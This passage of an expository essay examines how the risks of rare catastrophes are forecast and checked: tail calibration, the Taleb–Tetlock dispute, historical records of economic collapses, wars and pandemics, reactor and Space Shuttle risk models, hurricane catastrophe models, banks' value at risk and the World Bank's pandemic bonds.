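- **Severity.** For each outcome above t, the analyst computes z = [F(y) − F(t)]/[1 − F(t)], its position within the part of the forecast above t. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

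A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as t approaches the largest possible outcome. Both are necessary, since a forecaster can get the frequency of floods right and still underestimate their depth.

In principle, a strong enough form of ordinary calibration implies tail calibration. If outcomes follow the stated distribution every time a forecaster issues it, they also follow it in the tail. The weaker check that people use in practice does not guarantee tail calibration, because errors that cancel over all outcomes may not cancel among the extreme ones.

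Allen and colleagues demonstrate this with 81,548 day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two ways of correcting a weather model's output, one based on the logistic distribution and the other on a distribution from extreme value theory. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, and it would have passed the usual reliability checks, but the new check showed that its tail was much too thin. The extreme-value version looked well calibrated on the plots but failed some of the formal tests, on severity at the two lower thresholds and, narrowly, on occurrence at the highest.

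The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimeters of rain, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles, so about 2,400, 800 and 400 outcomes were above them. These counts matter more than the total number of outcomes, because with n independent exceedances the occurrence ratio has a standard error of roughly 1/√n. Measuring the ratio to within 20%, or two standard errors, therefore takes about 100 exceedances. For events with a true chance of 1%, that means about 10,000 forecasts, and more if the events are related, as rain at neighboring stations is.

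Weather services and large insurers can collect that much data, but someone who forecasts a once-a-century catastrophe each year would need 10,000 years to collect it. Even a large sample tests the tail only up to a finite threshold, and choosing that threshold involves the same compromise that McNeil faced with Danish fires.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

If nobody can check a forecast of the whole tail of the loss distribution, forecasters can answer simpler questions that people can check, such as whether a war will start by a given date. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, built his tournaments on such questions. Nassim Taleb has long argued that the answers are of little use for fat-tailed risks.

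In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) use terms from options trading to distinguish "binaries", which have a yes/no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the size of the event. They argue that most real exposures are vanilla, and that these are sensitive to black swans and model errors while binaries are largely immune. Hedging vanilla exposures with binary bets can therefore be disastrous.

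Taleb developed the argument alone in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020). He describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. If the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, the trader should bet against it because the average change is a fall of 2.3%.

Taleb compares how much losses above a high threshold K actually add to the average loss with a shortcut estimate, K times the chance of exceeding K. With a thin tail, the ratio of the actual contribution to the estimate approaches 1 as K grows, because losses that exceed a very high threshold usually exceed it by relatively little. With a power law of exponent α, the ratio approaches α/(α − 1), which is 2 for an exponent of 2 and 11 for an exponent of 1.1. Taleb concludes that a fat-tailed "collapse" or "disaster" has no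 typical size, so its probability alone is a poor guide to the harm to expect. He compares relying on that probability to buying health insurance that pays a fixed sum if the customer is "very ill", whatever the illness.

COVID-19 intensified the disagreement. In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2022), Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo objected to single-number forecasts of pandemics and called superforecasting a "masquerade". They accused its proponents of using "sports-like" tournaments to estimate the chances of losses of every size, which they argued should be done with extreme value theory. They limited their case for precaution to fat-tailed processes that multiply and threaten a whole system, and conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous.

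Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), replied that their program had never tried to estimate tails. American intelligence agencies wanted better probabilities for questions that would resolve soon, and experts chose questions about events that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 of these questions, the program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts.

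They argued that accurate forecasting and precaution serve different needs. Anyone running a warning system has to trade missed threats against false alarms. In their illustration, loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where there is no threat, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who catch the same share. Better forecasting reduces the false alarms that come with catching a given share of threats, but policymakers still have to decide how many to accept, and someone as worried about systemic risk as Taleb could accept a great many.

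Tetlock and colleagues also pointed to a gap in Taleb's position. Society can't prepare fully for every conceivable threat, and without some judgment of probability, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Deciding which risk claims are frivolous therefore requires the kind of judgment Taleb wanted to avoid. This seems right to me for any policy that has to choose between threats, though knowing how a process spreads can help narrow the list.

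They also conceded that they expected the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could handle tail risks. They accepted that estimating tails would require different methods, such as asking for whole probability distributions and using scores that heavily penalize forecasters who dismiss a rare event that then happens.

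Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the peace offer. Tetlock's side had cited the 2013 paper as recognizing that the two programs were complementary, and Taleb's side read it as saying "the exact opposite". Their main argument splits the contribution of losses above K into two parts:

contribution = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

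The first part is the shortcut from Taleb's earlier paper. The second covers the amounts by which losses exceed K, and with a fat tail it can be much larger than the first. If a distribution becomes more skewed, losses above K may become rarer but much bigger, so the first part can shrink while the second grows. Taleb and colleagues concluded that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the contribution. They also asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

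The rejoinder adds a result about errors for power-law tails, where the loss that has a chance p of being exceeded is proportional to p^(−1/α). If p is uncertain and could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average of that loss can be infinite even when the error in p is small. Only values of p near zero cause this. If a forecaster knows p to within a factor of two, the error in the loss is large but finite, at most a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5.

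### Two forecasters who both say 1%

Two forecasters might both give a 1% yearly chance to a loss above K and expect a Pareto tail beyond it, but disagree about the tail's exponent, α. If one believes α is 2 and the other 1.1, the overshoot term, 0.01K/(α − 1), is 0.01K for the first and 0.1K for the second.

| | α = 2 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above K | 1% | 1% |
| Average size of a loss above K | 2K | 11K |
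| Expected loss beyond K (the overshoot) | 0.01K | 0.1K |
| Full contribution to the average loss | 0.02K | 0.11K |
| Chance of a loss above 10K | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,260 |

The forecasters will always get identical scores on the question "will there be a loss above K?", although their expected losses beyond K differ by a factor of ten. Taleb is right that an insurer cannot use answers to that question to decide which forecaster to believe, however long or well calibrated the record is.

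The probability is still informative in this example, because for any fixed exponent above 1, the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Raising the chance from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected loss by ten, as much as changing the exponent from 2 to 1.1. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic the next year was 10% rather than 1%. On this arithmetic, the president should have been willing to spend far more on preparation, whatever the exponent.

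Yes/no questions can also reveal the disagreement if they cover more than one threshold. The overshoot term is a sum of probabilities, one for each size of loss above K, and the forecasters differ by a factor of eight at 10K. Taleb notes that matching a continuous exposure exactly would take an infinite series of bets, but a few well-chosen thresholds would reveal a difference this large.

Finding out who is right is much harder. If the true exponent is 1.1, separating the forecasters by their logarithmic scores on the 10K question would take about 15,000 years under the same two-standard-error test. Recording the size of every loss above K is more efficient, which supports Taleb's preference for whole distributions, but it would still take about 55 such losses, or 5,500 years. If K were instead the loss that one Danish fire in 100 exceeds, the country's 196 fires a year would produce 55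 such losses in under 30 years.

Extreme value theory therefore has the same problem that Taleb finds in tournaments. For pandemics and wars, a tail exponent is at least as hard to check as a superforecaster's estimate of 1%, and small changes in it can matter just as much. Taleb and colleagues believe the exponent is 1 or less for both. In that case, the formula in the example gives no finite answer, and the expected loss also depends on the upper limit.

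A yes/no forecast of whether losses will reach a threshold K leaves out how far they might exceed it. This objection doesn't apply when K is the worst possible loss, such as the death of everyone alive, because losses can't exceed K and the forecaster needs to supply only a probability. However, nobody would be left to score the forecast if that event happened.

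## What historical records of pandemics, wars and economic collapses show

Most estimates of how likely rare catastrophes are start from counts of past ones. This requires a list of events, a threshold for inclusion and a number of years to divide by, and there is usually more than one reasonable choice for each. Economic collapses are the easiest to count, because dozens of countries have output figures going back more than a century.

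### Economic collapses

Over the long run, shares have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills. Some economists think the difference compensates investors for the risk of a rare collapse. To find out how common collapses are, Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, assembled yearly output for 36 countries up to 2006. They counted every fall in output per person of at least 10% from peak to trough, whatever the cause. Their estimate takes three steps, and a fourth turns it into a chance per decade:

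1. Count the collapses. There were 152, with an average fall of 21% over three and a half years.
2. Count the years in which a collapse could have begun. The data cover 4,653 country-years, and countries spent 530 of them already in a collapse, which leaves 4,123.
3. Divide. 152/4,123 gives a yearly chance of 3.7%.
4. Convert to a decade. 1 − (1 − 0.0369)¹⁰ gives a 31% chance of at least one collapse. Simply multiplying by ten would give 37%, because it counts decades with two collapses twice.

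The estimated frequency of collapses depends a lot on the threshold. Barro's 2006 study counted only falls of at least 15% and found 60 in 35 countries, a rate of 1.7% a year, with an average fall of 29%. With the same threshold, the newer data give 1.9%. When Barro and Ursúa smoothed the data so that only lasting declines counted, the 152 collapses shrank to 70. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa, 2011) later extended the output data to 40 countries.

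The evidence on the largest collapses is much thinner. Only 14 of the 152 falls reached 40%, an annual probability of about 0.3%, and 12 of those are from the Second World War. Yet these 14 cases alone account for about three-quarters of the extra return on shares in Barro and Ursúa's model.

### Wars and the long peace

In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the chance of a new war between states is the same every year and that the sizes of these wars follow a power law. Aaron Clauset tested both ideas in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and set out the results again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Both fit the data, which covered 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the tail exponent was 0.53,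 low enough that the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

Clauset then asked whether the "long peace" since 1945 could be luck. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see how unusual this was, he simulated many histories, keeping the real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the historical list. A stretch at least as long and as quiet as the real one appeared in 62% of the simulations, and a burst as violent as 1914–1939 appeared in 11%.

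He also calculated how long the peace would have to last before chance became an implausible explanation. It would take about 100 years from 2003 if large wars kept occurring at the slow postwar rate, and only a few decades less if none occurred at all. The second case is already ruled out, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has killed far more soldiers than the threshold for a large war requires.

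The 62% is the chance of such a quiet stretch anywhere in 181 years. If someone had named 1940 as the turning point in advance, a direct comparison of the two periods would put the chance of so few large wars afterwards at roughly 10%. But people chose the date after seeing the world wars, so the true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these figures. Clauset concludes that any change can't have been dramatic. However, with 19 large wars before 1940 and five after, a 95% range for the new rate runs from about a fifth of the old one to a third above it, so a big improvement is still possible, as is no improvement.

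Earlier optimists had similar evidence. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war's decline "must be evident, even to the most hasty reader of European history". Europe had recently experienced nearly forty years of what he considered peace.

Clauset estimates that, if Richardson's rules hold, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (about 16.6 million) is 43% per century, plus or minus 1 percentage point. That margin is far too narrow to cover the uncertainty in the tail exponent, which has a standard error of 0.07. A simplified calculation with a single exponent gives a 37% chance, and varying the exponent within one standard error gives a range of 23% to 55%.

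### Two readings of the pandemic record

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known durations and death tolls. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. They calculated each epidemic's intensity, its deaths per year as a share of world population. The intensities fit a generalized Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 0.71.

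The researchers assumed that the distribution of epidemic intensity stays the same over time, but they let the number of new epidemics vary. If one epidemic has a probability P of staying below some intensity, then n independent epidemics in a year all stay below it with probability Pⁿ. Averaging Pⁿ over the years in a 20-year window and subtracting that average from 1 gives the yearly chance that at least one epidemic exceeds that intensity.

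Under the fitted curve, each new epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of being as intense as the 1918 influenza. Around 1918 there were roughly three new epidemics a year, so the recurrence time for one that intense was 91 years. The record for 2000–2019 implies about 0.7 a year, which lengthens the recurrence time to 400 years (95% interval 332 to 489). For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 had been by mid-2021, the recurrence time is 59 years (55 to 64). Restrictions reduced COVID-19 deaths, and if eight times as many people would have died without them, the recurrence time for an epidemic that intense is 209 years (182 to 244).

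These intervals cover only errors in the historical death tolls. The 400-year figure also depends on a count of about 14 epidemics in twenty years, and chance variation in that count would by itself widen the range to roughly 240 to 730 years.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. They fitted the distribution of total deaths for the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000, using the shadow-mean method to account for the size of the world population. The estimated tail exponent was 0.62, but the standard error is large enough that the exponent could be above 1, which would mean the distribution has a finite mean. Epidemics above the threshold killed 13.9 million people on average, but the shadow mean was 20.1 million.

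Both studies find a very fat tail, but they lead to different expectations because they measure different things. Marani and colleagues estimate how often an epidemic of a given intensity occurs, which may leave a reader thinking that a repeat of 1918, equivalent to about 44 million deaths a year in today's population, is a remote problem. Cirillo and Taleb estimate how bad a large epidemic is once it has happened. They give no yearly probability and argue for precaution whatever the frequency. Their list also includes the Black Death, which Marani and colleagues leave out because their list starts in 1600. The Black Death killed about a third of the people then alive, and the same rate today would kill 2.7 billion.

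Neither study establishes that the power law continues far beyond the record. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fitted a log-normal curve, which has a finite mean, to the same 72 epidemics and found that it fit about as well as a power law. Based on the published parameters, an epidemic with more than 100 million deaths is over twice as likely under the power law as under the log-normal, and one with more than a billion is about seven times as likely. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated much further, to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and estimated an average recurrence time of less than 12,000 years. Such a pandemic would have nearly a hundred times the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, the most extreme event in their record.

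Converted to the same units, the main estimates are:

| Event | Yearly chance | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person falls at least 10% in a given country | 3.7% | 31% |
| Output per person falls at least 15% in a given country | 1.9% | 18% |
| Epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 | 1.7% | 16% |
| War with at least 16.6 million battle deaths | 0.6% | 5% |
| Epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.25% | 2.5% |

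### Has the risk stayed the same?

Using these figures as forecasts means assuming that the future will resemble the period they cover, which is doubtful for economies. Barro and Ursúa found only six output collapses among 21 rich countries after the Second World War, or about 0.5% per country per year. Someone forecasting for a rich country today could defend a 5% chance per decade if the postwar calm reflects better institutions, or 31% if it reflects luck. The data stop in 2006, just before the global financial crisis. Barro and Ursúa prefer the worldwide record even for the United States, because they think its low number of disasters owes much to luck.

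Researchers disagree about whether the pattern of war has changed and, if so, when. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) lists studies that found possible breaks around 1950 and 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. Clauset calls the apparent stability a mystery, given how much population, trade and weapons have changed since 1823. He raises the possibility that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia have offset the peace among European powers.

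The pandemic estimates depend just as much on the rate at which new diseases emerge. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that this rate has been rising as people disturb animal habitats. If the rate tripled, the recurrence time of a 1918-like epidemic would fall from 400 years to 127.

### Old death tolls and missing cases

Both pandemic teams tested whether unreliable death tolls could change their results. Cirillo and Taleb varied every toll at random by up to 20%, and separately deleted up to seven events. Marani and colleagues varied theirs by up to 50%. The tail stayed fat in every test. But random errors partly cancel out, unlike a bias shared by many old sources. Estimates of the same toll can also differ by more than the tests allowed. Cirillo and Taleb's table gives a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza. They used 58.5 million, and Marani and colleagues used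 about 32 million.

Missing events distort estimates of how often epidemics occur more than estimates of the tail's shape. Only 11 of the 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list began before 1400, probably in part because nobody recorded the others from that period. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 200,000 deaths is 1% when counting from 429 BC, 3.7% from 1500 and 6.5% from 1850. Combined with the same fitted tail, these rates imply an epidemic with more than 100 million deaths every 2,100, 580 and 330 years, respectively. COVID-19 doesn't affect any of these counts, because the list dates from April 2020 and gives it 133,500 deaths.

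Catastrophes also destroy the records needed to measure them. Malaysia and Singapore have no output figures for most of the Second World War, and Barro and Ursúa dropped both countries because keeping them would have made collapses look rarer. An older dataset had filled such gaps with guesses, one of which showed Mexico's output following a smooth trend through its revolution and civil war.

### Catastrophes that arrive together

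Many of Barro and Ursúa's 152 collapses came from the same few shocks, so they were not independent. In a slightly wider group of 39 countries, 74 of 169 collapses occurred in the two world wars and the Great Depression. Treating the 152 collapses as independent gives a 95% range of about 3.1% to 4.3% for the annual chance of a collapse. Counting each world war and the Depression as a single shock that hit many countries widens the range to roughly 1.8% to 5.6% a year, or 17% to 44% per decade. Adding more countries does little to narrow it, because the same shocks hit them too.

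Pandemics, wars and economic collapses are also connected. Most of the deepest economic collapses were consequences of war, and Barro and Ursúa suggest that the 1918 influenza contributed to the slump of 1920–21. Adding up separate probabilities for the three therefore counts some disasters twice, and multiplying the probabilities underestimates how often the disasters coincide.

### Records that only survivors can read

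No historical record can contain an event that killed everyone. If 1,000 planets each had a 10% chance of human extinction per century and another 1,000 each had a 0.1% chance, people would survive ten centuries on about 349 planets in the first group and 990 in the second. Historians on every surviving planet would find no past extinctions, so they couldn't tell from this record alone which group their planet was in.

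Philosophers disagree about whether survival itself counts as evidence that a planet is safe. Someone who counts it, and who initially thought safe and unsafe planets equally likely, would raise the chance of living on a safe one from 50% to 74% after a thousand years of survival, while someone who doesn't would stay at 50%. Even for those who count it, a thousand years of survival is weak evidence.

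This problem barely affects the estimates above. The 1918 influenza killed 2 or 3% of the world's population, which left plenty of people to record it. Smaller catastrophes can also provide indirect evidence about extinction if a hazard comes in all sizes, but not if it has no small version. With a tail exponent of 0.71, events at least a tenth of a given size are about five times as common as events of at least that size, so smaller events would usually have come before the largest one.

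### Hazards with no past cases

For a hazard that has never occurred, the 3/n rule still gives an upper limit. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which implies an upper limit of about 3.7% on the yearly chance of such use. For a ten-year-old technology, the same reasoning gives a limit of 26% a year, which is almost no help.

A forecaster can instead borrow a base rate from a broader class of events, but the estimate will then depend largely on which class they choose. If moving the starting date changes the estimated chance of a large epidemic sixfold, choosing between classes such as "new weapons" and "new industrial technologies" could easily change an estimate by more.

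Barro and Ursúa's approach is more useful here because they counted collapses by their effects rather than their causes, so their 3.7% already includes some collapses with unforeseen causes. Taleb's casino could have counted its losses the same way. In the same record, the average fall was 21%, and Germany's had reached 74% by 1946. We can't use the record to work out how much of the 3.7% to assign to a particular new hazard, or how much that hazard has added to it.

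## Engineering and insurance models tested by later disasters

Even when a catastrophe has never happened, the smaller events that could lead to it may have a long record. In the early 1970s, no American commercial water-cooled reactor had melted its core, but pumps, valves and generators had failed many times. Engineers can combine the failure rates of such parts to estimate the probability of a meltdown, and insurers do much the same with storms and buildings. Later events have tested several of these models.

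### Multiplying failures

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the failures if they must all occur together, and adds them if any one failure is enough. Adding is close to exact when the probabilities are small.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years on average, and then needs at least one of two diesel generators to keep its cooling pumps running. A generator fails if it doesn't start (0.6%) or if its fuel supply fails (0.4%), so its chance of failure is about 1%. If the two generators fail independently, the chance that both fail during a power cut is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance of losing all power is then 0.05 × 0.0001, or 1 in 200,000.

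If 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables every generator at once, such as contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake, the chance that both generators fail becomes 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00059. This is about six times as high as it would be if the failures were independent.

| Yearly chance of losing all power | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
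| Two generators | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Three generators | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 40,000 |

If failures are independent, a third generator cuts the risk a hundredfold. With the shared cause, it cuts the risk by only 15%, and an analyst who overlooked that cause would underestimate the risk by a factor of 500.

The error grows if the same cause also cuts the outside power. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. If waves that high arrive once in 1,000 years, the yearly risk is at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how many generators stand at the same level.

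### Reactor meltdowns

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of one hypothetical reactor disaster at about 1 in a million per reactor per year. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a meltdown by calculation instead of polling. Sixty people worked on it over three years under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT. They used event trees to trace what could happen after an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, as each safety system worked or failed. They used fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail. They then added the probabilities of the paths that ended in a meltdown and got 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

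Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the 3/n rule, that record could rule out only risks above 1.5% a year, 300 times the study's figure, so the low estimate came almost entirely from the model. The study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. It also concluded that the team was unlikely to have overlooked a type of accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

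A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the study's summary as more confident than the limited data justified. An outside review set up by the commission in 1977 concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's official number, disputed this conclusion and argued that the study's estimate of the meltdown probability could not be too low.

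*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three commercial accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000. That is four times the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000, though still within the estimate's uncertainty factor of five. If the predicted rate were correct, the probability of three or more accidents in that time would be about 4%. With only three events, a 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. The estimate was probably too low, but it lies within this range, so half a century of operation isn't quite enough to prove that.

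The comparison also depends on whether the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima count as one event or three. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) therefore gives a total of three to five meltdown events. The Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, so counting them separately makes the record look more informative than it is. The 1975 study covered only American water-cooled designs, which excludes Chernobyl's.

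Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already knew about. At Three Mile Island, inadequate control-room instruments contributed to the meltdown, and at Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that existing analyses didn't cover. On this view, the known risks produced one meltdown in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports a similar defense from specialists, who say that most analyses cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant, so outsiders are wrong to read them as estimates of total risk. This vindicates the method for the failures it includes, but regulators and people living near plants need to know the total risk.

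### The Space Shuttle

NASA long resisted calculations of this kind. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything." The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

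Feynman noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure implied only one loss in 300 years of daily launches. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets carried no crew.

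The loss of Challenger was by itself strong evidence against the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. It happened on the shuttle program's 25th flight, and 24 safe flights followed by a loss are nearly 800 times as probable at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight as at 1 in 100,000. Experience can therefore quickly show that an estimate is far too low, even though distinguishing 1% from 0.1% takes centuries with one trial a year.

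The engineers were also too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flights to reconstruct the risk at each stage. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after the accidents. Hamlin estimated the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, a figure Benjamin and colleagues reproduce. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 12%, so the early successes were weak evidence of safety.

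On space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets to a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. The officials predicted erosion with a formula for a curve fitted to data points that lay as much as a factor of two above or below it.

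NASA's director of Shuttle operations later told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that the agency's official estimate before Challenger was a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a Shuttle on each flight. A study just after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78, and by 1998 a new analysis had lowered it to 1 in 234. Five years later, foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged Columbia, and the program ended with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the actual risk just before Challenger was five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. Cross and Vesely give a general reason for such gaps in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, which is that analysts usually model a mature rocket, after testing and flight have removed many early faults.

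### Hurricane models and Andrew

An insurer can't learn much about its largest possible hurricane loss from its own claims, because such storms are rare and the buildings in their path keep changing. A catastrophe model estimates the loss in five stages:

1. **Hazard.** Simulate many possible storms, each with a yearly probability, a track and wind speeds.
2. **Exposure.** List the insured buildings, with their locations, construction and rebuilding costs.
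3. **Vulnerability.** Estimate what share of each building's value a given wind would destroy.
4. **Loss.** Multiply value by damage, then apply deductibles and policy limits.
5. **Exceedance curve.** For each amount, add up the chances of the storms that would cost at least that much.

Suppose an insurer covers $10 billion of property on one coast, pays all damage in full and faces only three possible storms:

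| Storm | Yearly chance | Share of value destroyed | Loss | Chance of at least this loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 2% | $200 million | 6.1% |
| Strong | 1% | 15% | $1.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Extreme | 0.2% | 40% | $4 billion | 0.2% |

The average yearly loss is $33 million. If the property doubles in value while the weather stays the same, an insurer still using the old value will put the chance of losing at least $3 billion at 0.2%, one-sixth of the true 1.2%.

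Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, American insurers estimated catastrophe losses from the premiums they collected and did not monitor the value of the property they covered, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Coastal property values had soared, and Florida had gone 17 years without a major hurricane. Karen Clark, who founded the modeling firm Applied Insurance Research, told Business Insurance that people had believed the worst case was about $7 billion. Andrew cost insurers $15.5 billion, and at least 11 of them failed.

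Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that the loss could exceed $13 billion, far above the industry's early guesses, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, instead describe $13 billion as the top of its estimate. Either way, the model came much closer to the actual loss than the industry did. But AIR already knew where Andrew had landed and how strong it was, so the result tested the model's exposure and vulnerability stages, not its estimate of how often such storms occur.

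One accurate estimate is also weak evidence of skill. The Independent's *Hurricane may cost firms dollars 15bn* reported a "best educated guess" of $15 billion that Nicholas Balcombe, who ran a firm of loss assessors, made on the day of the landfall. His guess was closer to the actual loss than AIR's estimate.

The stronger case for models is that the loss from Hurricane Andrew should have been foreseeable. Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, pointed out that Andrew's winds were nearly the same as those of Hurricane Hugo, which had struck South Carolina in 1989. The difference was that Andrew hit a county with more than half as many people as that entire state. Even so, current models give different loss estimates for a storm with the same track and strength. Insurance Journal reports estimates of $70 billion to $100 billion for a repeat of Andrew, and more than $200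 billion for a direct hit on Miami.

### Banks' value at risk

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks measured trading risk mainly by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1 in 100. Banks can check such a forecast more often than reactor engineers can check theirs. If a 1-in-100 figure is correct, losses should exceed it on average two or three times in 250 trading days. Under rules dating from 1996, regulators treated ten or more such losses in that period as a sign that the model was wrong, since that many would occur under a correct model in only about 1 year in 4,000.

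These checks gave little protection against a change in the markets. Banks typically estimated risk from a few recent years of prices, which before 2007 were mostly calm. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, such a day should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. A wrong distribution or an outdated standard deviation in the model is a far more plausible explanation than chance.

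Value at risk also leaves out how much a bank loses on its worst days, which is Taleb's objection to yes/no forecasts.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In mid-2017 the World Bank extended catastrophe insurance to disease. It sold $320 million of bonds whose investors would lose money if an outbreak met preset conditions, and arranged another $105 million of similar contracts called swaps. The $225 million of Class A bonds paid 6.5% a year above LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and the $95 million of riskier Class B bonds paid 11.1% above it (World Bank, 2017).

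While the bonds were on sale, Artemis, a news service covering this market, reported that Class A investors had a modeled 4.92% chance of losing any money and an expected loss of 3.57%. Sellers of catastrophe bonds usually quote these figures per year. If these figures are annual, the extra interest was about 1.8 times the expected loss, and the chance of a Class A payout within three years was about 14%.

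For a coronavirus, the conditions for a payout included 250 deaths in the Bank's developing member countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, exponential growth, and a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak. COVID-19 first met the growth condition in the period beginning March 31, 2020, and AIR, which independently judged whether the conditions were met, confirmed this in mid-April. According to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2020), the fund's governing body allocated $195.84 million to 64 of the poorest countries on April 27, and the last of the money reached them by September 30. Class B investors lost all their principal, and Class A investors lost a sixth of theirs, the most that class could lose for a coronavirus.

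Critics had attacked the design of the World Bank's pandemic bonds before COVID-19. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,000 people without triggering a payout, reportedly because too few people died in any other country (GlobalCapital, *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, called the bonds "designed to fail". LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* objected that by mid-2019 investors had received more than countries facing outbreaks had.

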